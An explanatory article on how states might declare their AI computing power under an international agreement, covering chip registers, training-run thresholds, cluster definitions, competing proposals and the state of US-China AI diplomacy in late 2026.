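# National declarations of AI computing power in an international agreement

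## What a national compute declaration is

A national compute declaration is a formal statement in which a state tells other states, or an international body, how much computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) it holds or has used. Governments already file comparable reports on nuclear material, certain toxic chemicals and substances that damage the ozone layer. No known agreement in force requires such reports on AI computing power. The idea appears in draft agreements under which states would limit, or at least monitor, the most capable AI systems. To draft such a limit, negotiators need to know how much computing power exists and who has it.

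"Compute" is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from AI chips, also called accelerators, which are processors designed mainly for this work. An AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters. A training run is a computation that sets or changes those parameters. Once it ends, the same kinds of chip can run the model for its users, which is called inference. Both jobs consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) decided whether unfamiliar processors were AI chips partly by looking for circuits dedicated to that multiplication, fast memory, and support for the short number formats common in training.

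One chip is far too slow to train a large model, so operators link thousands of them into a cluster. A cluster is a set of AI chips that are in one place, or networked so that they can work on one task. The leading cluster that Pilz and colleagues knew of in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It held 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households use. Its hardware cost about $7 billion.

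The main reason to count compute rather than data or algorithms is that computing hardware is bulky, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to see. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who advise the United Nations, points out that large clusters are physical and detectable, that their capacity comes in measurable units, and that a single company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The scientists think states could verify the amount of compute, and its split between training and inference, today or soon. They concede that nobody can yet reliably verify the inner workings of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems) to another party's satisfaction.

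### Stock, rate and use

A declaration can report three easily confused quantities. The stock is the number of chips a state holds on a given date. The rate is how fast those chips can calculate, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where a floating-point operation is one basic arithmetic step. The use is the total number of operations (FLOP) that a particular training run performed.

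Colossus can serve as the example. Its stock was 200,000 chips. Pilz and colleagues put its rate at 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, which works out at 10^15 per chip. This is the theoretical maximum that the chipmaker advertises, and real work falls short of it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that xAI trained one model on the whole cluster for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) and got 40% of the maximum out of the chips. The use would be:

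2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP

Running half the cluster for 180 days would give the same use from half the stock. If the cluster stood idle, stock and rate would be unchanged and use would be zero. A figure for chips therefore shows what a country could do from now on, while a figure for training runs shows what it has already done. An agreement that caps the size of runs needs figures for runs, and one that caps build-up needs figures for chips. A chip count alone would soon be inadequate, because performance per chip in the leading clusters rose by a factor of 1.6 a year, according to Pilz and colleagues. A country could replace old chips with new ones, report the same number every year, and gain considerably more computing power.

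### A total or a register

States could also choose how much to break the figures down. An aggregate declaration gives national totals only. An itemised register lists each site with the number and type of its chips. For an invented country the register might look like this:

| Site | Chip type | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Northern campus | Nvidia H100 | 200,000 |
| Port campus | Nvidia H100 | 70,000 |
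| University centre | Nvidia H100 | 30,000 |
| National total | | 300,000 |

An aggregate declaration would consist of the last line alone.

The register can be wrong in two ways, which nuclear inspectors have long described in terms of correctness and completeness. It is correct if what the state declared is true, and complete if the state declared everything it should have. If inspectors count 20,000 chips at the university centre and the register gives a different number, the register is incorrect. If the country also keeps 50,000 chips in an unlisted warehouse, the register is incomplete. Visits to the three listed sites won't reveal the warehouse, so finding it requires other evidence.

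An aggregate declaration combines the two errors in a single total. The declared total is 300,000 and the true total is 340,000. The gap is only 40,000 because the university's overstatement offsets part of the omission at the warehouse. An outsider who somehow learned the true total would see the gap but not know which sites to check. This is a strong argument for the register, though secrecy is the argument against it.

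### What a declaration could be for

The simplest use of a declaration is as a baseline. A freeze, a ceiling and a percentage cut all need a starting figure. If the parties debate that figure after the limit takes effect, each will argue for the number that suits it. A declaration made beforehand at least records what each state claimed.

Declarations can also provide early warning, but this places greater demands on the data. It takes a series of declarations to show that one country's capacity is growing faster than its commercial market would explain, or that a large cluster has appeared where none was planned. Fast growth is also normal. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading clusters doubled every nine months between 2019 and early 2025, a factor of 2.5 a year. States would therefore have to agree on what counts as unusual growth, and a figure a year old would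 already be badly out of date.

Declarations can also reassure rivals. A government that cannot see its rival's capacity has reason to plan for the worst case, and the rival, seeing those plans, has reason to do the same. The UN Scientific Advisory Board hopes that verified claims could become a common source of information about AI capacities and so lower the risk of an arms race. It also names detection and deterrence as purposes. Deterrence may work even before any limit exists, because a state found with a cluster missing from its signed declaration has been caught lying, not just staying silent. But declarations reassure only if rivals believe them, and the Board says self-reporting does not replace outside checks. Even an honest figure can frighten a rival if it is higher than the rival had guessed.

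### What could go wrong

Governments will worry first about what other states could learn from the declared figures. The Board calls this the "transparency-security tradeoff" and considers it most acute where basic facts such as location or compute capacity could reveal other strategic information. If an itemised register includes a defence laboratory, foreign planners can see where it is and how much AI work it can do. Chip types are also sensitive. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese firms were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while they built up their own supply, in which he thought them "probably many years behind". A Chinese register by chip type would let Washington check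 that assessment and see how many restricted chips had reached China despite the restrictions.

Countries can also treat a published total as a target to beat. A ministry that wants money for data centres could make a strong case by citing an official table that shows its country in second place. This worry seems weaker than the one about secrecy, because rough public estimates of national shares already exist and anyone can quote them. A declaration would add official standing and whatever the public estimates had missed.

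False figures are the most awkward worry for drafters, because a state's incentive to overstate or understate its chips depends on how the agreement will use the declarations. If a state with 1 million chips expects a 20% cut from its declared baseline, it can declare 1.25 million and still be allowed 1 million after the cut, so it gives up nothing. If the agreement instead sets the same ceiling for every state, or sends inspectors to the states with the most chips, the same state gains by declaring too few. Checks designed to find hidden chips would not detect overstatement, because the extra chips do not exist. Leaving the limit undecided until states have filed their first figures would weaken both incentives somewhat, though governments can guess what is coming.

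### How much compute exists, and where

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates the world's AI computing capacity by adding up chip sales from financial reports, company disclosures, analysts' notes and press coverage. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, measured here by peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average power consumption of New York City. The estimate covers chips sold or delivered by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It leaves out chips from smaller makers, and some of the chips it counts may not be in operation.

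The evidence on national shares is older and thinner. Pilz and colleagues collected public data on about 500 large clusters and found that roughly 75% of their total performance was in the United States and 15% in China as of March 2025. They estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of world capacity. They believe the overall distribution is still broadly representative, but warn that country shares could change dramatically. The data exclude clusters with less than 1% of the performance of the leading system of their day. The shares are based on where clusters are located, and many clusters rent out capacity over the internet, so a Chinese or European firm may be using chips counted in the US share.

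Multiplying the two results gives only an unreliable estimate of about 11 million H100-equivalents for the United States and a little over 2 million for China. One result is based on sales and the other on known sites, their coverage differs, and the countries' shares may have changed since March 2025. Nobody can say with confidence from the public record what either country holds, which is an argument for declarations.

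### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China, which have the largest shares of AI computing power, have begun to talk about AI but have not announced any talks about counting that power. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passage from each government. The passages are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where Beijing writes "AI". Neither mentions chips or an exchange of figures. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other.

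Bessent gave some details of the agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, so the two governments were in dispute over compute the same week their leaders met.

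That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese readout, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control. The readout also promised greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

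Bessent announced the most specific result the next day, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that a human must always be involved before a major military operation goes ahead. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account named no limits on military systems, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A compute declaration is much more demanding, because it needs written definitions, numbers, and some way to check them.

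Trump told the APEC leaders in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). A day later, in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details on what these would contain or when negotiations would start. The two statements suggest that Washington might consider exchanging figures directly with Beijing well before it would report to an international body. The United Nations has its own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026).

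There was no movement on compute in early December. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin had issued a joint statement after meeting in Shenzhen, but its topics, as listed in The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), include nuclear risk reduction and not AI. On 3 December the White House and six AI and chip companies agreed dates for implementing a domestic accord, including the end of 2026 for hiring external auditors of model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). That accord does not require any state to disclose anything to another. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026), and a trade truce between their countries is set to expire on 10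 January.

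## What existing proposals would have states declare

Several groups of researchers have drafted the duties that states would have to settle in talks on counting compute. The most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets out what a state would have to report, when, and to whom. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until developers can do so safely. Under the draft's fifteen articles, the United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body would receive the declarations. The researchers concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they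 call their numbers guesses.

### Reporting training runs in advance

Under the draft, a state must report every training run above 10^22 FLOP to the Technical Body before the run begins, whether a ministry or a private company does the training. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training, which is further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP. The lawful runs that states report would therefore fall between the reporting threshold and these limits. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which would have been illegal under the draft.

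These thresholds are tiny compared with what the largest clusters can do. Running at 40% of its theoretical maximum, Colossus would pass the reporting threshold in about two minutes and reach the banned level after three and a half hours. Under the proposal's fairly optimistic assumptions, sixteen H100 chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

The report must include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and the Technical Body can ask for more documents. The training run cannot start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing, so the report is closer to a permit application than to a declaration. The rule also applies to other countries that join. If France joined, a French company would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector before it could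 train a medium-sized model.

AI developers guard their code and data closely, and the draft tries to protect them. Staff of the Technical Body see the data under supervision, the site logs their access, and inspectors may not take data or storage devices away. But another article requires the Technical Body to pass everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the United States and China so that each can run its own checks. The draft leaves negotiators to reconcile these rules. An agreement meant only to inform other states could avoid the problem by keeping the FLOP estimate and dropping the code and data.

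States would have to report training runs that are about to start and any unreported run they later discover. They would not have to list models that companies trained before the agreement, although by the proposal's count there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. A government therefore could not rely on these reports to learn which models a rival had already trained.

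### The chip register

Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each state would have to submit a register of its "covered chip clusters". These are sets of chips with more combined capacity or memory than 16 H100s, a limit chosen partly because very few individuals own that much hardware. For each cluster, the register would list the location, the type and quantity of chips, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers where available, and the interconnects that carry data between chips. The state would have to submit an updated register at least every 90 days.

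For the port campus in the earlier example, with its 70,000 H100s, the entry would list an address, a description of the network and up to 70,000 serial numbers. The serial numbers tie the entry to physical objects, so an inspector can ask to see a particular chip. Training with 2025 methods needs much higher network bandwidth than inference, so readers can judge from the network description which of the two the site is suited to.

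Between updates, a state must give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad, and wait for the Technical Body's approval. In an emergency, it can move the chips first and notify the Technical Body as soon as practicable. Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the Technical Body has certified their destruction. Otherwise, a state could write off 5,000 chips and run them elsewhere. These rules would let the Technical Body largely predict each new register from the previous one and ask about any difference.

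States must also have all covered clusters in declared facilities by the 120-day deadline. Scher and colleagues expect large data centres to stay where they are, under private ownership, while the chips in some small clusters move to bigger sites. They think governments could find the large data centres within days or weeks, but that centralising the chips could take longer because it may require new buildings.

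Their commentary therefore offers a tiered alternative. States would declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. The drawback, according to the commentary, is that delay gives states more opportunities to hide chips. Tiers would still suit a first declaration, because the earliest entries would be the sites that other governments can most easily check for themselves.

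The draft also requires states to register military clusters, though it allows less intrusive monitoring at sensitive facilities, with more automation and less access for foreign inspectors. As a precedent, the paper cites the 1991 START I treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their declared strategic arms in a classified annex. It notes that precedent shows a provision is feasible but does not guarantee that it will work.

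Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, had already sketched a similar duty. In Baker's hypothetical agreement, states notify an international organisation of the existence, locations, technical specifications and unique identifiers of their cutting-edge AI chips, and update the information regularly. They do the same for the machines that make the chips, which would give other states some warning of future growth. Baker sets no minimum cluster size or interval for updates, and leaves open exactly which chips count. The scheme is meant to show that methods from nuclear arms control could be adapted to chips, and Baker says explicitly that it is not a policy suggestion.

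Baker also answers the objection that locations are too sensitive to share. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. This is good evidence that governments can accept such disclosure when they care enough about the danger. It is less clear whether they care enough about AI, and Baker concedes that states will probably accept less burdensome verification for AI as long as its security risks are a relatively low priority.

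In both schemes the state reports on itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would get much of the information from companies instead. It proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that could halt training above a chosen size. Chipmakers and chip factories would report their production volumes, technical specifications and sales records to a global registry. Chain-of-custody records would track the chips' movements, owners and declared uses after manufacture.

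A country's holdings would therefore be worked out from other parties' records, which is an advantage over a national claim that nobody can check against other evidence. The advantage is smaller when the chipmaker and the buyer are in the same country. If a Chinese factory sold chips to a Chinese ministry, for example, the factory's report of the sale would still come from within China.

### Starting with less

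Governments are unlikely to start by declaring 70,000 serial numbers, so Scher and colleagues describe a path of six stages, which they present as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. In stage one, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. The two countries, possibly with others, start to track AI hardware, chips and research, and "make limited declarations of such data". Scher and colleagues do not define "limited".

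In stage two, the United States and China exchange confidential disclosures once a year on "high-consequence AI systems". For each system they give its purpose and capabilities, the hardware it runs on, and the locations and capacities of data centres, but not the model's parameters or algorithms. They also notify each other before major training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds. Other countries begin voluntarily disclosing how many data centres and large-scale models they have above agreed thresholds. The American and Chinese disclosures serve as a standard template for countries that join later. Negotiations on binding limits follow in stage three, and the full agreement, including the register, takes effect in stage four.

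The stage-two figures would be a poor baseline for a later limit. The bilateral disclosures are organised around AI systems, so they could miss an idle cluster or one running nothing of high consequence. The counts of data centres from other countries are even cruder. A country with ten data centres of 20,000 chips each would report ten, while a country with the same capacity in a single data centre of 200,000 identical chips would report one.

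So far, the United States and China have skipped the limited declarations of stage one, but their planned incident channel resembles the secure communication channels of stage two.

Nuclear history gives some support for starting modestly. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. International inspections covered research reactors before they covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. But an early inspection system that concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite it. Policymakers greatly strengthened the system only after that failure. Scher and colleagues similarly consider voluntary declarations of chips politically easier but inadequate, because each of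 the two powers would assume that the other was hiding some.

### How large is large enough to declare

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight proposals from 2024 and 2025. Four set thresholds, and the other four are studies of verification that do not specify thresholds. Baker's 2023 paper is not among the eight; "Baker" in the comparison refers to a later, co-authored paper.

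The other two of the four plans with thresholds are *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre. Both ban activity above an upper limit and require a license for it above a lower one. Their figures below come from Koopmanschap and Barten, and the conversions into H100s are approximate, assuming 10^15 FLOP/s per chip.

| Threshold | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
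|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban: size of training run | 10^25 FLOP (see below) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Ban: size of post-training run | none given | 10^23 FLOP | none given | none given |
| Ban: processing speed | none given | none given | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) |
| Licence or monitoring: size of training run | none given | 10^22 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
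| Licence or monitoring: post-training | none given | 10^22 FLOP | if it increases the model's capabilities | none given |
| Licence or monitoring: processing speed | none given | 16 H100s | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

The comparison gives no separate monitoring threshold for post-training in the draft by Scher and colleagues, but they define a training run to include fine-tuning and other later training, so the general threshold of 10^22 FLOP applies. The comparison also lists 10^25 FLOP as a strict ban for Al Ramiah and colleagues. In their paper, however, they give that figure as an example of an initial ceiling in regulatory proposals and say that crossing it would trigger "higher scrutiny". Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, so the entry may well reflect what the group intended, but it is safer to treat the figure as an illustration.

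The lowest threshold at which any of these proposals would ban a training run is a thousandth of the highest. A university with 500 H100s would have to be registered under Scher and colleagues' proposal and would need a licence under Miotti and colleagues' speed threshold, but would fall below Aguirre's threshold.

A project can also be within a plan's limit on run size but over its ceiling on speed. The 90-day run imagined earlier for Colossus, of about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, is about 600 times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. It is within the limit on run size that Miotti and colleagues share with Aguirre, so a developer could in principle get a licence for it. But Colossus runs at 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is twice Aguirre's ceiling and twenty times Miotti and colleagues', if those ceilings apply to a single cluster. A declaration for either of these last two plans would therefore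 need to give the speed of each cluster as well as the size of each run.

### Totals or registers

Most of these proposals call for itemised reporting. Koopmanschap and Barten found a registry of chip locations in seven of their eight sources and some form of reporting on compute use in five. They do not count the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues as including a location registry, although its chain-of-custody records would contain much of the same information.

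| Proposal | Purpose | What goes into the declaration | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, full agreement | Halt | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents; training runs above 10^22 FLOP | Itemised, with serial numbers |
| Scher and colleagues, stage two, United States and China | Confidence between rivals | High-consequence systems, their hardware, data-centre locations and capacities; notice of major runs | Itemised by system |
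| Scher and colleagues, stage two, other countries | Transparency | Numbers of data centres and large models above agreed thresholds | Totals only |
| Baker | Verifying rules on training | AI chips and the machines that make them | Itemised, with unique identifiers |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Pause | Chip production and sales, then movements, owners and uses | Itemised, from companies |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | Ban at the top, licences below | Chip locations and compute use | Registry |

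The only totals in the table are counts of data centres and models. None of these plans depends on a national total of computing power, because their thresholds limit the size of a training run or the speed of a cluster, not how much compute a country may own altogether. An inspector could not tell from a total of 2 million H100-equivalents, for example, whether a company in that country is running a banned training job. Inspectors would need the total only if an agreement limited the country's whole stock.

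A halt requires the most complete declarations. Suppose a state leaves 1,000 H100s off its register and runs them at 40% of their maximum speed. The hidden cluster would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days, enough to break the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose. The same cluster would need 79 years to reach the 10^27 FLOP limit of the two licensing plans. The 1,000 chips would be less than 0.01% of a national total of 11 million, the rough estimate for the United States, and nobody would notice the omission.

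Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing capacity to come under control through declarations when states join, which leaves outsiders to find whatever the states left out. This reliance on declarations explains why the draft asks for so much detail, and it is also the draft's weakest point. They judge that outside detection becomes much harder below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but the register covers clusters as small as 16. For clusters between those sizes, the agreement would depend heavily on domestic authorities being honest and thorough.

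Companies applying for a licence have to identify themselves and describe their plans, so a government could compile much of its declaration from applications it already holds. Companies also have a motive to apply, since operating without a licence would put their business at risk. But the applications would not cover anything that needs no licence. Under Aguirre's speed threshold, a country could have thousands of clusters with 900 H100s each and no licence file on any of them. Koopmanschap and Barten record that both licensing plans include a chip registry, but they do not give the minimum size for registration, which would determine whether those clusters appeared anywhere.

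If the purpose is transparency, states can accept much coarser figures. A rival can still judge roughly where it stands from a total that is wrong by 5%, and the total reveals no addresses. It would also serve as a baseline for a later cap, unlike the data-centre counts in stage two. Yet the staged path goes almost straight from counts and selected systems to a register of individual chips, with no step where states declare their total computing power. An aggregate declaration would fit between the two, but negotiators who wanted one would have to write most of the text themselves, starting with which chips to include.

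## Which chips and clusters count towards the total

The agreement has to define which processors are AI chips, when separate chips form one cluster, and how large a cluster must be to count towards a national total. The draft by Scher and colleagues addresses all three in its definition of a covered chip cluster, which must exceed 16 H100s in capacity or memory. Chips form one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) in total, or if they work on tasks together over a network.

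### Which chips are AI chips

The draft defines AI chips as circuits designed mainly for AI computation, though the term may also cover other hardware that owners can effectively repurpose. It leaves the exact wording to an annex. Scher and colleagues concede that there is no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they count any set of chips that could train or run AI models and exceeds the size limit.

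The most powerful AI chips are easy to classify because their fast memory and multiplication circuits set them apart from, say, smartphone chips made in the same factory. Gaming and workstation cards are harder to classify. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card of 2025, has 32 gigabytes (GB) of memory to the H100's 80, and is probably less than ten times slower in AI work. The draft's memory limit is 1,280 GB, so if gaming cards count as AI chips, 41 RTX 5090s in one building would make a covered cluster, and some animation studios would have to register.

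Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards from their analysis and leave open whether anyone could use them to break an agreement. Nobody seems to know how much capacity this omits. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call for a precise estimate of the computing power that people could pool from consumer cards and from small and medium-sized clusters. A workable compromise would be to declare gaming and workstation cards only if they are in data centres, where operators already keep inventories. Officials would then not have to ask households what is in their computers.

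Single powerful chips outside any cluster raise a similar problem. The draft calls only for states to make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales and notice when someone assembles a new cluster. Scher and colleagues considered registering every such chip, but they expect few to be unaccounted for once the clusters are registered.

### When chips form one cluster

The draft gives three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, 24 chips in total, as an example of a covered cluster. Two such servers have exactly 16 chips, just too few to qualify. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack with 72 chips, is a covered cluster by itself.

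The bandwidth condition applies to chips in different places. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the links inside AI hardware but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. Two hobbyists with home broadband therefore do not count as a cluster. Large cloud companies' data centres, however, often exchange data much faster than 25 Gbit/s, so on a literal reading a company's whole national network could be one cluster. This would not affect a national total, because each chip still counts once. But an itemised register would be useless if the company entered its whole network on one line, so each site needs its own line, with a note of the sites it is linked to.

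The original draft measured clusters by capacity alone, so developers could spread a training run over many small groups of chips, each below the limit. In April 2026, MIRI announced the memory limit to address this. For example, if a hypothetical chip had a third of the H100's speed and the same 80 GB of memory, an owner could leave 48 of them unregistered under the capacity limit, but only 16 under the memory limit.

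The post estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and forces the evader to use five times as many locations. These estimates are rough because they come from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to scales nobody has tried. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* also recommends both a memory threshold and a compute threshold for clusters.

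### Why sixteen

The size limit follows from the draft's limits on training runs. An H100 can perform at most about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, roughly twice its 16-bit speed. Scher and colleagues assume that a developer gets half of that in practice, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then deliver:

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

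At that rate, a run takes 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the size at which a state must report it, and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins. An unregistered cluster can therefore do work that should have been reported, but would need years to reach the banned level. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of the maximum, as in the Colossus example, the times are 18 days and five years.

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is less effective at enforcing the ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP, because sixteen H100s can do that much computation in 73 days. Scher and colleagues mention that the limit might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents, which would increase the time to 146 days.

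Scher and colleagues also have practical reasons for setting the threshold at 16 H100s. That many chips cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, so a few old games consoles would not reach the threshold. Smaller clusters are also harder to find. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably still fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They admit that finding clusters of 16 will be challenging, and chose that number partly because anything lower would be harder still.

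The right limit depends on the agreement. If negotiators accepted the same two-year delay but banned only runs above 10^27 FLOP, as the two licensing plans do, the same calculation would give a limit of 16,000 H100s. Negotiators who used the limit of 16 in an agreement with a much higher threshold for banned runs, or with no ban, would be asking for thousands of declarations they might not need.

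### What each lower threshold adds

An invented country with 2 million H100-equivalents shows what each threshold costs and gains. Its chips are spread over sites of six sizes.

| Size of each site (H100-equivalents) | Number of sites | Combined capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 4 | 800,000 |
| 20,000 | 30 | 600,000 |
| 3,000 | 100 | 300,000 |
| 300 | 600 | 180,000 |
| 40 | 2,500 | 100,000 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
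| Total | 8,234 | 2,000,000 |

The next table applies five thresholds to these sites. The last column shows how long a cluster exactly at the threshold, the largest that could stay undeclared, would take to reach 10^24 FLOP under the 8-bit assumptions above.

| Threshold (H100-equivalents) | Sites declared | Capacity declared | Share of capacity | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 | 800,000 | 40% | 2.8 hours |
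| 10,000 | 34 | 1,400,000 | 70% | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 134 | 1,700,000 | 85% | 12 days |
| 100 | 734 | 1,880,000 | 94% | 117 days |
| 16 | 3,234 | 1,980,000 | 99% | 2 years |

Lowering the declaration threshold from 100,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents adds 30 sites and 30 percentage points of capacity. Lowering it from 100 to 16 adds 2,500 sites but only five percentage points. Those 2,500 sites hold 40 H100-equivalents each, and many would belong to university departments and small firms that have never filled in an arms-control form.

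If the declaration only needs to give a baseline, 1,000 seems a reasonable threshold. The government has to collect figures from 134 sites and can estimate the remaining 300,000 H100-equivalents from sales records. Even if that estimate is off by 20%, the national total is off by only 3%. For a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, 85% coverage would not be enough, because a developer could break the ban in 12 days on a cluster that nobody had to declare (or in 29 days under the slower assumptions used earlier).

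It is uncertain how closely real fleets resemble this one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 H100s, and that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Sites above the lower mark are thus 8 to 90 times as numerous as sites above the higher one, compared with 22 times in the invented country. But the estimate covers data centres of every kind, and AI chips may be more concentrated. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that the vast majority of AI capacity sits in relatively few large data centres. If so, a high threshold would catch more of that capacity than the table suggests.

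Public evidence on how much computing capacity small sites hold is limited. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's catalogue of the largest sites had located only 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, though Epoch AI did not try to find the smaller sites. A first round of declarations with a low threshold would show how much capacity the small sites hold, and negotiators could then raise the threshold if it was very little.

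Any threshold also gives owners a reason to stay just below it. The draft forbids states from splitting up clusters or moving chips between sites to escape the definition. It also bars them from spreading chips across so many sites that monitoring becomes infeasible, and the Technical Body can order them to consolidate the chips.

### Chips in boxes, broken chips and chips without power

Under the draft, chips in the same place form a cluster even if they are not plugged in, so seventy boxed H100s in a warehouse are a covered cluster. This seems right, because boxed chips can be used soon after installation, and excluding them would encourage stockpiling.

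Suppose that of the 70,000 H100s at the port campus from the earlier example, 55,000 are running, 8,000 are in racks waiting for a grid connection, 6,000 are in boxes and 1,000 are broken. The draft would have the state declare all 70,000, whereas a count of running chips would give 55,000, which is 21% less. A state that could choose its own rule could therefore shrink or inflate its total without adding or removing any chips. A rival needs the larger figure to judge what the site could do next year and the smaller one to judge what it can do now, so the simplest solution is to declare the full number and split it by status.

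Chips also stay on the register when they are switched off. If the Technical Body cannot determine what chips are being used for, the draft requires the state to power them down while inspectors keep checking that they stay off. Barnett treats this as a last resort because the owner loses all income from the chips.

New chips can go uncounted after they leave one set of records and before they enter another. The draft would have monitors follow each chip from the factory through packaging, testing and sale until someone installs it in a declared cluster. A simpler declaration without this tracking would need a line for chips that have arrived in the country but not yet reached a site. Otherwise, a large delivery could be missing from the figures for months.

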